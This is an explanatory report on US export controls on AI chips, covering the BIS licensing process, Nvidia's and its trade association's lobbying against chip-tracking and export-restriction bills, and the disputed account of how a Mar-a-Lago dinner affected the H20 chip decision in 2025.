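# Corporate investment pledges, lobbying and US export controls on AI chips

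## How does the US government decide which AI chips may be exported?

Export controls are rules that forbid sending certain goods or technology abroad without government permission. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to AI chips, the processors used to train and run artificial intelligence models. Two American firms, Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD, design many of the most powerful ones. The government mainly wants to keep these chips from China, whose military could use them, and from companies and countries that might pass them on to China.

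Permission to export can be worth billions of dollars to a chip company and can determine whether a foreign government gets the data centres it wants. Companies and governments seeking permission lobby officials, promise to invest in American factories and data centres, give money and ask to meet the president. People disagree about whether any of these efforts influence the decisions. Judging that requires knowing who decides, under what law, and how much of the process outsiders can see.

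### The law and the agencies

The US government controls AI chip exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which Congress passed as part of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. ECRA is in sections 4801 to 4852 of title 50 of the US Code, and the four-digit section numbers used here are from that title. It gives the executive branch power to list controlled items, require licences for them and punish violations, but does not itself name any chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and amends the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations. BIS also grants the licences and investigates violations.

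Section 4814 of the U.S. Code, *Administration of export controls*, requires the president to rely on the secretaries of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and on other agency heads "as appropriate". That wording gives the president a lot of discretion. A 1995 executive order set out how departments review each other's licensing decisions, and in ECRA Congress only expressed the view that licensing should be consistent with it.

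The office that leads on chip exports can therefore change, and anyone hoping to influence a decision first has to find out which office is really making it. In November 2026 BIS (2026) announced a major rule on renting out the computing power of AI chips. It described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security staff, neither of which is named in Section 4814. The law firm WilmerHale took the phrase as a sign that the agencies had disagreed over whether to issue the rule at all (*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

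### One sale, step by step

Suppose Nvidia wants to sell several thousand H200 chips to a cloud company in China. The H200 is a powerful chip, one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell line.

BIS judges chips mainly by their total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second at its peak, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 16,000. BIS has changed its measures over time, partly because companies can design chips to fall just under the limits. The first rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), also included a test of how fast chips could exchange data with one another. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced that test with one based on performance density, which is processing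 power relative to chip area. Chips a little below the new limit could fall into a "gray zone" where the seller had to notify BIS first, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*.

Whether an export needs a licence depends on the destination and buyer as much as on the chip. Before November 2026, exporters needed a licence to ship AI chips to about 40 countries, and to ship them anywhere if the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, Macau or another state under a US arms embargo (Legal 500, *'AI Diffusion' 2.0*, 2026). BIS then added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk of diversion, in which chips are passed to a buyer or country they were not licensed for. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals that involve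 only preapproved entities.

So Nvidia needs an export licence, the government's permission for this export to this buyer. It applies electronically, and section 4815 bars any application fee. BIS then examines the chip, its intended use, the reliability of every party and any available intelligence.

How hard it is to get an export license depends on the review policy, the stated rule for judging applications. Under a "presumption of denial", officials start out expecting to refuse the application, while under a "presumption of approval", which covers many buyers from allied countries, they start out expecting to grant it. Under "case by case" review, they start with no presumption either way. In January 2026 BIS moved chips up to the H200's class from presumption of denial to case by case for China, provided that they score below 21,000 on TPP and stay under a limit on memory speed. In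 its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS expected the change to bring 100 more applications a year because companies are more likely to apply when they have a chance of approval.

Next comes review by the other departments. BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, the part of the regulations on licensing, sets a deadline for every stage:

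- BIS has 9 days to approve the application, announce that it intends to deny it, or refer it to other agencies.
- The departments of Defense, State and Energy have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. The regulation treats silence as no objection.
- If they disagree, the application goes to the Operating Committee, a panel of officials from the agencies, whose chair decides within 14 days. The applicant may put its case to the committee in person.
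- A dissenting agency has 5 days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which votes within 11 days. Only an official at the level that requires Senate confirmation can sign that appeal.
- A further 5 days and 11 days cover an appeal to a board that the Commerce Secretary chairs. Here the head of the dissenting department must sign.
- That department head then has 5 days to appeal to the president.

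The stages add up to 90 days, the limit within which BIS must resolve every application or send it to the president. A Defense Department expert who thinks a sale is dangerous can delay it for a few weeks. To block a sale that the Commerce Department is determined to approve, the Secretary of Defense has to take up the case personally and either win a vote or bring the matter to the president.

The clock on a licence application stops while BIS checks the buyer abroad, seeks assurances from a foreign government or negotiates with the applicant. Much of the review consists of that negotiation. If BIS intends to refuse, it must tell the applicant which changes, if any, would allow it to reconsider, and the applicant has 20 days to respond. These negotiations usually end in a licence with conditions attached. For the H200, the conditions include screening of the buyer's customers and tests of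 the chips by an independent American laboratory before each shipment.

An export licence covers only the chips, uses and parties named in Nvidia's application. A false statement makes it void from the day of issue, and BIS can revoke it without notice. Section 4820, in the U.S. Code's *Enforcement* provisions, lets officials inspect goods after delivery, issue subpoenas, seize shipments and make arrests. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the controls assume an ability to verify the end user after sale and to detect diversion through third countries, but provide no built-in means of doing either.

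Renting makes the problem worse, because a Chinese company can use a chip in Malaysia without importing it. The November 2026 rule tries to close this gap by requiring a licence for chips going to any data centre that gives companies based in China or other embargoed countries more than 12 million TPP of computing power in total. That is about 750 chips rated at 16,000 TPP each. Data centres already above the limit must obtain a licence within 90 days after the rule takes effect to continue the service, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

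### What outsiders can see and challenge

The Administrative Procedure Act requires most federal agencies to publish a proposed rule and take public comments before they finish it, and lets people harmed by the rule ask a court to strike it down. Section 4821(a) of the U.S. Code exempts export controls from both provisions, except in penalty proceedings. BIS relied on that section in January 2026 to put its H200 rule into effect on the day of publication, without a proposal or comment period. In 1991, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on agency procedure, found that an equivalent clause in the previous export law made licensing decisions "final and unreviewable".

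BIS often invites comments, but usually after the rule has become law. The November 2026 rule took effect on the 19th, and its comment period runs until 19 January 2027. The "AI diffusion rule" of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system from the last days of the Biden administration, gave the public until 15 May to comment. Most of its requirements were to begin the same day, as the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted in *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

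Because of this exemption, a chip company that loses an argument with BIS cannot take the ordinary route to court, and neither can a competitor or citizens' group that thinks BIS was too lenient. The exemption does not mention claims under the Constitution. Even the legal basis of the newest rule may be hard to test in court. WilmerHale noted that BIS used to advise that selling computing power as a service fell outside its regulations, and that the agency had lobbied for a bill to extend its authority. With courts mostly unavailable, anyone who wants a decision changed has to persuade the officials who made it, which makes a meeting with those officials more valuable to honest and dishonest applicants alike.

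Congress can see somewhat more of the process than the public can. Under section 4821(c), the president must give the Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs committees advance notice of changes to the regulations and the reasons for them. Section 4820(h) keeps licence applications, licences and decisions confidential and exempts them from freedom-of-information requests, unless the Commerce Secretary finds that release would serve the national interest. The chair or senior minority member of a committee with jurisdiction can demand the files, but the committee may publish confidential ones only if the full committee finds that secrecy is contrary to the national interest. A later addition to section 4815, which the trade-law site CustomsMobile reproduces, entitles Congress to a list of applications with the applicant, buyer, estimated value and outcome.

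Until late 2026, the public had to rely on leaks and on what companies and officials chose to disclose. On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licence files for Nvidia and AMD. The committee said in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) that the requests covered 3.4 million AI chips for China and the approvals more than 879,000, about a quarter. It called the release the most detailed public disclosure in ECRA's history.

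BIS can also regulate one company at a time. This power rests on ECRA's general grant of authority, since the Act's licensing section does not spell it out, and on regulations such as BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*. Paragraph (b) of that regulation lets BIS inform a company "individually by specific notice" that a particular export needs a licence because the risk of misuse or diversion is too high. The notice can be oral if a letter follows within two working days, and BIS does not have to tell the company's competitors.

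In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a weaker chip made to fit earlier limits, then reversed course in July. It has since used the same method on AI models. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a June 2026 Commerce directive that required the AI developer Anthropic to get licences before any foreign person could use its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. The argument for this power is that the Bureau of Industry and Security can stop a dangerous sale in days. But an official can also impose a burden on one firm by letter and then offer to withdraw it, and neither step has to be published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal of rules.

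### Where pressure can be applied

A company or foreign government that wants a different outcome can seek it at four points. Changing the rule has the largest effect, because a new threshold or review policy applies to every later application. The final text of the rule is public, but most of the conversations that led to it are not.

A licence is a narrower target for lobbying because it covers one buyer and one quantity, but the sale depends on it. Delay matters as much as refusal because exporters cannot ship while they wait. In February 2025, BIS officers put some applications on "hold" while the new administration reviewed its policy, according to a trade association quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025). BIS staff could not tell companies when the pause would end.

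The conditions attached to a licence get less attention, but they can decide whether it is worth having. A cap on volume, or a requirement to disclose who rents the chips, may cost a seller more than a few weeks' delay would. Because BIS negotiates conditions with the applicant, some contact between regulator and company is normal, and contact alone proves little.

Finally, exports depend on enforcement, including whether BIS chooses to enforce a rule at all. The diffusion rule became law in January 2025. In May, amid protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, and Morrison Foerster describes lasting confusion over which parts still applied. BIS formally removed most of the rule only in November 2026, so for eighteen months the written law differed from the law in practice because of that announcement.

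The table lists the main decisions on AI chips. From April to December 2025, the government made its chip decisions through notices and announcements, without publishing a new rule for any of them.

| Date | Decision | Form |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence requirement for advanced AI chips going to China | Rule |
| October 2023 | Performance density test; licence requirement widens to 43 countries | Rule |
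| December 2024 | Controls extend to high-bandwidth memory, a key component of AI chips | Rule |
| January 2025 | AI diffusion rule sets up worldwide licensing | Rule |
| January 2025 | New checks for the factories that make advanced chips | Rule |
| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence to sell the H20 to China | Notice to the company |
| May 2025 | BIS will not enforce the diffusion rule | Announcement |
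| July 2025 | Government agrees to license H20 sales to China | Assurance to the company |
| December 2025 | President Trump says Nvidia may sell the H200 to approved Chinese buyers | Announcement |
| January 2026 | H200-class chips for China move to case-by-case review | Rule |
| November 2026 | Controls on remote access; five more countries; end of the diffusion rule | Rule |

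## How do chip companies lobby on export controls?

Chip companies hire lobbyists, work through a trade association, give money to campaigns, advise officials on technical questions and send their chief executives to see the president. Nvidia spent $90,000 on federal lobbying and had four lobbyists in 2022, the year the government first restricted AI chip exports. In 2025 it spent nearly $5 million and had 34, according to the federal filings cited in CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*. The law requires fairly detailed disclosure about hired lobbyists but very little about the chief executives' meetings.

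### What the law makes public

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires organisations that lobby federal officials, beyond a small threshold, to register and file a report every quarter. The report includes the lobbyists' names, the subjects and bills they worked on, the chambers of Congress and agencies they contacted, and an estimate of the total cost to the nearest $10,000. Lobbyists also report their political donations twice a year.

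A company does not have to disclose which officials its lobbyists met, when they met, or whether they argued for or against a bill. It also does not have to break down its lobbying spending by subject. Nvidia's lobbying in the third quarter of 2026 covered export controls, 6G networks, quantum computing and competition policy, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*, but the public sees only the total spent.

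The Act also defines lobbyists narrowly. A person counts only if they contact officials more than once and spend at least a fifth of their working time for that employer on lobbying over three months. A chief executive who phones the president every week can stay well below that time threshold. Contacts count only if the official works for Congress or holds a fairly senior post in the executive branch, so a conversation with a career licensing officer at BIS falls outside the Act. The Act also excludes public comments on a rule, written answers to an official's specific question, and communications with an agency about an investigation it is running.

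Companies can calculate their lobbying spending using the tax code's definition instead of the one in the Lobbying Disclosure Act. The tax code's definition adds lobbying of state governments and appeals to the public but covers fewer federal officials. Nvidia uses it, while the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI use the Act's definition. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) points out that their figures therefore can't be compared exactly.

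### How much the companies spend

The table gives a rough comparison of federal lobbying spending in 2026, in millions of dollars. First-quarter figures come from the advocacy group Tech Oversight, second-quarter figures from The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, and third-quarter figures from Infobae. Nvidia's second-quarter figure is calculated from its reported growth of 53.5% between the second and third quarters.

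| Company | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.3 | 1.4 | 2.15 |
| Anthropic | 1.6 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| OpenAI | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.53 |

The big cloud companies, which are among Nvidia's largest customers, spend more on lobbying, but their lobbying covers many issues besides chips. In the first quarter, Google's parent Alphabet spent $4.1 million and Microsoft spent $2.6 million. The social media company Meta spent $7.1 million. AMD is not on Tech Oversight's list, and its lobbying on chip exports is known mainly from news reports.

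CBS News also reported a total of nearly $10.5 million for a lobbying effort that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, helped to run, but gave no breakdown. The figure cannot cover 2025 alone, because Nvidia and the industry's trade association together spent about $6.8 million that year. It is very close to the sum of Nvidia's own spending since the start of 2024: $640,000 that year, nearly $5 million in 2025 and about $4.9 million in the first nine months of 2026. If the figure is that sum, it includes everything Nvidia lobbied on, from 6G to quantum computing, and none of the association's money. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, gives higher figures for Nvidia, about $6 million for 2025 and slightly more for the first nine months of 2026.

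By any count, the lobbying sums are small compared with the sales at stake. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia took in $2.4 billion from selling its less advanced chips to China in the three months to October 2026. That is more than a thousand times its lobbying bill for the third quarter. Nvidia could afford to spend far more, so the totals are a poor guide to its influence.

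The trade association's political action committee, which collects voluntary donations and passes them to candidates, gave Representative Michael McCaul $11,000 between 2016 and 2026. McCaul is a senior Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which oversees export controls, and no other member received more from the fund. Gregory Meeks, the committee's top Democrat, received $2,500 and has since criticized Nvidia over, among other things, its reported gift towards the White House ballroom. Nvidia had no such fund until August 2026, when it filed papers for one that lets eligible employees give up to $5,000 a year, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Washington Influence With New PAC As AI Regulations Loom*.

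### The trade association

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) has represented American chipmakers in Washington since 1977. It spent a record $1.8 million on lobbying in 2025, including $250,000 for outside firms, and listed the Commerce Department first in its filings. In March 2026 it honoured the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, at an event on American leadership in semiconductors.

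A company can use a trade association to argue in the name of a whole industry. Teter has sat on SIA's board since 2018, and a former SIA official told CBS News that he came to dominate it. The former official said that the association was "echoing what Nvidia was saying" and that Nvidia would strike out even a polite line recognising officials' national security concerns. Nvidia's spokesperson called Teter "forthright" and said that he engages in "respectful back-and-forth". SIA did not comment.

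The claim that Nvidia took over the association rests mostly on that one anonymous account. SIA's opposition to tighter controls is easier to establish. Chris McGuire, a China expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, said on the record that SIA has been "very opposed" to bills that would tighten them. But members besides Nvidia also have customers in China, and they may have opposed tighter controls without any pressure from Teter.

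### Technical advice

Officials need help from the companies' engineers to write export controls. A limit on processing performance or memory speed can miss its target if its drafters misunderstand the chip, and the chip's designers know it best. Asking them is sensible as long as the government has enough expertise to check their answers.

The government's expertise on export controls has shrunk. The Wire China (2025) reported that the administration had gutted the National Security Council and that specialists were leaving the Commerce Department. "Imagine trying to build a nonproliferation regime with no physicists," a former official told the magazine, which described the loss of expertise as a golden opportunity for Nvidia. In 2026 Nvidia added government experience of its own by hiring Bruce Andrews, a former Commerce Department official who had also run government affairs at the chipmaker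 Intel, as its chief external affairs officer.

Many congressional aides have no technical background. Former staffers told the news site Semafor that Nvidia counted on this and got a range of bills weakened as a result, according to *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), Freedom Bunker's summary of Semafor's report. The staffers were anonymous and had been on the losing side of some of the arguments over those bills. Their accounts are hard to confirm or rebut because companies' advice to aides leaves almost no public record unless a company puts it in a formal comment.

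Companies also give BIS their views on individual licences. Teter, for instance, took part in talks on the conditions for H200 sales. The Commerce Department calls such talks "longstanding practice" in Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026).

### The chief executive's meetings

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has done much of the company's most important lobbying himself. On 3 December 2025 he discussed export controls with President Trump, then met Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee behind closed doors. Brown (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators*, describes a mixed reception. Senator Mike Rounds called it "a very healthy discussion". John Kennedy, another Republican on the committee, stayed away because he did not consider Huang an objective source on whether to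 sell chips to China. The meeting excluded Democrats, and Elizabeth Warren, the committee's top Democrat, accused Huang of lobbying in secret.

Huang told reporters that he supported export controls, but that restrictions had not slowed China's progress in AI. He also said that the United States should offer China the most competitive chips it could, because China would not accept deliberately weakened ones. Days later, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers.

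According to US officials quoted in Mint's *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks—and testing Trump’s truce*, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been working on tighter restrictions and believed that the president agreed with them. The officials said that Huang then called Trump and recommended the sales, upending months of planning in one conversation. They spoke anonymously, and some may have favored the tighter restrictions, but nobody has to report such calls, so the public depends on accounts like these.

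In May 2026 Huang went with Trump to Beijing. The White House had initially left him off the delegation, reportedly to avoid a fight with Republicans who favour a harder line on China. Trump then changed his mind, phoned Huang and picked him up in Alaska while Air Force One refuelled, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*. By then Huang also needed Beijing's help. Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but Beijing had told its companies to pause their orders and no chips had shipped. Huang hoped Beijing would allow the deliveries and ease its own export curbs on rare-earth magnets and on gallium, a metal used in chipmaking.

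Four months later Huang and Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, sat at the head table with Trump at the White House state dinner for China's leader, Xi Jinping. The following week Huang was due back for a meeting on AI with Trump and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson. On the day of that meeting, Politico reported that Nvidia and AMD were asking the administration to press Congress to drop restrictions on chip sales to China.

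In Transformer's *Not everyone’s happy about Jensen Huang’s direct line to Trump*, a Republican operative said of Nvidia's chief executive, "He's in the building constantly." Five people, including a White House official, described Huang as heavy-handed or said that he bypassed senior officials. Transformer cautioned that its sources had various reasons to criticize him, including jealousy. Nvidia did not respond to Transformer's questions.

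### The GAIN AI Act

Much of the lobbying since 2025 has been over the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. Congress has passed one every year for decades, so a measure that might never get a vote of its own can become law as part of it. The House and Senate each write a version, and then party leaders and committee chairs negotiate a single text. A company that wants a provision removed needs to persuade only a few of these negotiators, or a president they will listen to.

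In 2025 Nvidia led a successful campaign against the GAIN AI Act (Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence) with the White House's support, Eastland reports. The bill, sponsored by Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, would have given American companies first claim on advanced AI chips before Nvidia and others could sell them to China. The final defence bill did not include it.

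Huang's public statements were hard to reconcile with that campaign. On the day he met Trump and the senators, he told reporters that American companies should have "the best and the most and first". He said something similar to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. Banks replied that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill, and that Huang had called it "detrimental" to the United States. Huang said he did not recall the comment, which he had made to reporters a year earlier, and did not know the details of the bill. Banks's $5 million figure matches Nvidia's entire lobbying budget for 2025, so it overstates what the company spent on the bill.

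The White House's support probably mattered more than the money. An opinion article in The Business Times, *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, links the bill's disappearance to Huang's meeting with Trump. The timing alone does not prove the meeting caused this, because negotiators settle much of the defence bill before they release it.

### The Chip Security Act and the dispute over tracking

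The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025 to curb smuggling, would have the Commerce Department require that advanced AI chips sent abroad come with a way to check their location. As drafted, it allows three methods: data centre inspections, statements from the chips' owners, and signals from the chips themselves, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Its supporters include Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who had worked on his own tracking bill.

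Signal timing is the hardest location check to cheat. A trusted server at a known location sends a message to the chip, which replies with proof of its identity. Because nothing travels faster than light, a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. The reply does not reveal the chip's exact location, but the researcher Erich Grunewald, quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, describes this as a way to rule out that a chip is further away than its intended buyer. For example, it can rule out that a chip sold to a buyer in Kuala Lumpur is in Beijing. Satellite positioning would work less well, because its signals do not get through data centre walls and are easy to fake.

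Nvidia told congressional staff in 2025 that the Chip Security Act's location-tracking requirement could not be met, former staffers told Semafor. The company said that tracking would take entirely new technology and that smugglers could easily fool it, and its lobbyists said they feared it would create new security holes. One former staffer said that a committee spent six months countering what Nvidia had told other offices. In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer argued in a blog post that building backdoors and kill switches into chips would help hackers. The act would show where a diverted chip was, but it does not call for a kill switch.

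In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that it had built software that could show which country a chip was in. It had been demonstrating the feature privately for months. Yet in March 2026 SIA opposed the bill, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster said in November 2026 that the reaction of Nvidia's representatives in technical discussions had been "yeah, of course we can do this", but that they never put it in writing.

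One former staffer accused Nvidia of lying to Congress. Nvidia was developing the feature in the same year that it reportedly told congressional staff it was impossible, which supports the charge. But Nvidia's warning about faked locations concerned a system that a determined smuggler could not defeat, which is different from software that a cooperative customer installs. A stronger reason to doubt Nvidia's objection is that the bill also accepts inspections and company statements, which need no new technology.

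Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment on Foster's account. In October it had told MIT Technology Review, which later published that account, that the diversion found so far was insignificant compared with the computing power China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). With this argument, Nvidia disputed the need for tracking without addressing whether it is possible. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, which it described as a "new piece of technology", so that the US government could audit where the chips are.

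### The AI OVERWATCH Act

The AI OVERWATCH Act would limit the executive branch's control over chip exports to China. Brian Mast introduced it in the House, and the Foreign Affairs Committee, which he chairs, approved it 42 to 2 in January 2026. The committee's version would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain chip licences for China, and Congress could block them by joint resolution, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. A joint resolution needs the president's signature or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto, so Congress would rarely stop a sale that the president wanted.

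The Senate version, which Banks sponsors, is tougher because it bans some sales outright. In December 2026 Eastland described a ban of at least 18 months on selling Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described a revised text that would make the ban on the most advanced chips permanent. Both sources also mention limits on renting such chips from data centres abroad.

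Nvidia and AMD mainly wanted the administration to press lawmakers to remove the AI OVERWATCH language from the defence bill, according to the Politico report from September 2026, which Asianet Newsable summarised. They also wanted changes to the Chip Security Act, but did not seek a rollback of all controls on China. Industry officials said that chip companies would struggle to carry out some of the provisions. The companies argued more broadly that sweeping restrictions would push China to develop its own chips faster and cause American firms to lose the Chinese market.

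The Business Times article, which favours the bills, considers a version of this the strongest case against them, since shutting Nvidia out would give its Chinese rival Huawei a protected home market to grow in. However, Beijing had already told companies to hold back on buying the H200 when Washington was willing to allow its sale. China was protecting that market itself, so American sales may do less to slow Huawei than Nvidia suggests.

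### Who lobbied on the other side

The bills' main backers in Congress come from both parties. Banks has worked on export controls with Warren. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, its top Democrat at the time, both supported the idea of location tracking early on, according to Reuters. At the December 2026 hearing, Banks complained that Huang had privately lectured most of the committee's members and had called the label "China hawk" a "badge of shame".

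AI developers have an interest too, because the controls restrict the chips available to their Chinese competitors. Anthropic listed the export controls in the AI OVERWATCH Act among its lobbying subjects in the third quarter of 2026. The filing does not have to state a position, but Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has argued publicly for strict limits on chip sales to China. Anthropic spent more on lobbying than Nvidia in the first half of 2026, although both companies also lobbied on many other subjects. For chip exports, it is therefore too simple to say that all the money in AI lobbying is on the side of no regulation, as Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, has complained.

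Foreign governments also objected. Beijing denounced the measures in July 2026 (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). European leaders urged Washington to drop the MATCH Act, a companion bill that would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking tools to China. The bill's opponents won a concession for toolmakers such as the Dutch company ASML. An earlier text would have banned them from servicing restricted machines already in China, but the revised text would require US permission instead.

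### Where the bills stand

The Senate's draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill incorporated the three measures in July 2026, but the bill stalled when a vote to begin debate failed on 14 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. On 22 July the House passed its own version, without comparable chip provisions. That left the outcome to private negotiations, where Nvidia had won the year before. White House officials gave congressional staff feedback on the measures in late October, according to The Information's *Nvidia’s Next Headache*.

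Then Nvidia lost much of its standing in Washington. On 12 November Huang resigned after admitting to an affair with Alice Huang (no relation), who was an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that US authorities were investigating over suspected chip smuggling to China. US officials suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence. China denies it, Huang has said he never believed it, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November after Trump pressed the directors, which angered members of both parties. Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both backed adding chip restrictions to the defence bill.

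On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include the three measures in the final text of the defence bill. People familiar with the matter told Eastland that the measures had changed little in the negotiations. The White House has signalled that it will support some of them, and Trump has repeatedly said that China should not have Blackwell chips. Both chambers still have to pass the bill and Trump has to sign it.

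Nvidia spent about as much on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026 as in all of 2025, when it defeated the GAIN AI Act. The White House supported the company throughout that earlier fight, but Nvidia entered the final weeks of 2026 amid a scandal and with the president under pressure from his own party. Democrats take over both chambers of Congress in January, and Nvidia has been looking for Democratic lobbyists. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in the new Congress that would require advanced chips to verify that they are licensed before they can connect.

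## Did a dinner and an investment pledge save Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025?

The dinner and the pledge did not save the H20, Nvidia's weaker chip for the Chinese market. On 9 April 2025, NPR's *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (Feng and Allyn, 2025) reported that the White House had put a plan to restrict the chip on hold. Sources said this happened after Jensen Huang attended a $1 million-a-head dinner with President Trump and Nvidia promised new investment in American data centres. On the same day, the government told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. Huang needed three more months to get that decision reversed.

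The first version of the story kept circulating after it was corrected. Gizmodo's *Nvidia Chip Sales Continue in China After CEO's Visit to Mar-a-Lago* called $1 million for $16 billion in sales "a pretty good return on investment". Four months later, NPR's *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15%* (2025) still reported that Trump had allowed H20 sales that spring and left out the restriction. In 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in a statement on the Senate Banking Committee's website that Huang had found time for the dinner but not for an hour of public questions from Congress.

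### The plan to restrict the H20

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had used H20s among other chips, released a chatbot that rivalled American ones. The H20 was the most powerful AI chip Nvidia could legally sell to China. It is especially good at inference, which means running a finished AI model to answer users. In February Warren and Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, jointly called for export controls on the H20.

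A think tank quoted in Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* argued that the Chinese company Tencent had installed H20s in a facility for training a large model. The group wrote that this very likely breached existing limits on supplying Chinese supercomputers, and that DeepSeek had probably breached them too.

Two of Feng and Allyn's sources said officials had been working on the H20 controls for months and could have imposed them as early as the week of Monday 7 April. Chinese companies had expected the restriction. They bought $16 billion worth of H20s in the first three months of the year, according to a report in The Information that Feng and Allyn cite. Nvidia (2025) recorded only $4.6 billion in H20 sales between 27 January and the start of the licence requirement, so most of those purchases were probably orders it had yet to deliver. Nvidia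 therefore had a large backlog at risk when Huang went to Florida.

### The dinner on 4 April

The dinner took place on Friday 4 April at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's private club. Feng and Allyn reported the price of a seat but not who paid for Huang's, so Gizmodo's joke about the return on $1 million assumes a payment they did not establish. They also wrote that it was unclear whether Huang had spoken to Trump there.

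Mint's *With billions at risk, Nvidia CEO buys his way out*, published in August 2025, reports that Huang told the president at the dinner that selling the H20 in China did not threaten national security, and offered to invest up to $500 billion in AI infrastructure and supercomputers in the United States. Mint interviewed current and former officials in the United States and China and people close to Nvidia, but did not name the people who described the dinner. Some of them worked for Nvidia, and by August they had reason to portray their chief executive as persuasive.

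### Two conflicting reports on 9 April

Feng and Allyn's story went out on Wednesday 9 April, and one member station's copy is timestamped 4:25 p.m. Nvidia confirmed in its quarterly results that the government told it of the licence requirement that day, but has not given the hour. The story's sources may have described a real pause that had just ended, or been wrong about the plan.

Two anonymous sources who knew about the plan told Feng and Allyn that the White House had put it on hold after the dinner, but only one of them connected the change to Nvidia's promise of investment. A third anonymous source, familiar with the workings of BIS, said the controls had been delayed partly because the bureau lacked staff. BIS had lost several senior officials in February, including the country's most senior export control expert.

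The staff shortage could explain why the controls were still not in force in April, months after officials began work on them, but not a decision to shelve them just after a dinner. It still makes the timing less suspicious, because an understaffed bureau might well miss a target date by a few days without White House intervention.

The White House and the Commerce Department did not respond to NPR, and Nvidia declined to comment. There was also no draft rule to check the story against, because the government imposed the requirement by notifying the company. If officials prepare such a notice and then decide not to send it, they leave no public record.

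### The pledge on 14 April

On Monday 14 April Nvidia announced that it would produce up to $500 billion of AI infrastructure in the United States. The same day, the government told the company that the H20 licence requirement would stay in place indefinitely. The public did not yet know about the requirement, so the pledge looked like Nvidia's side of a bargain that had already succeeded.

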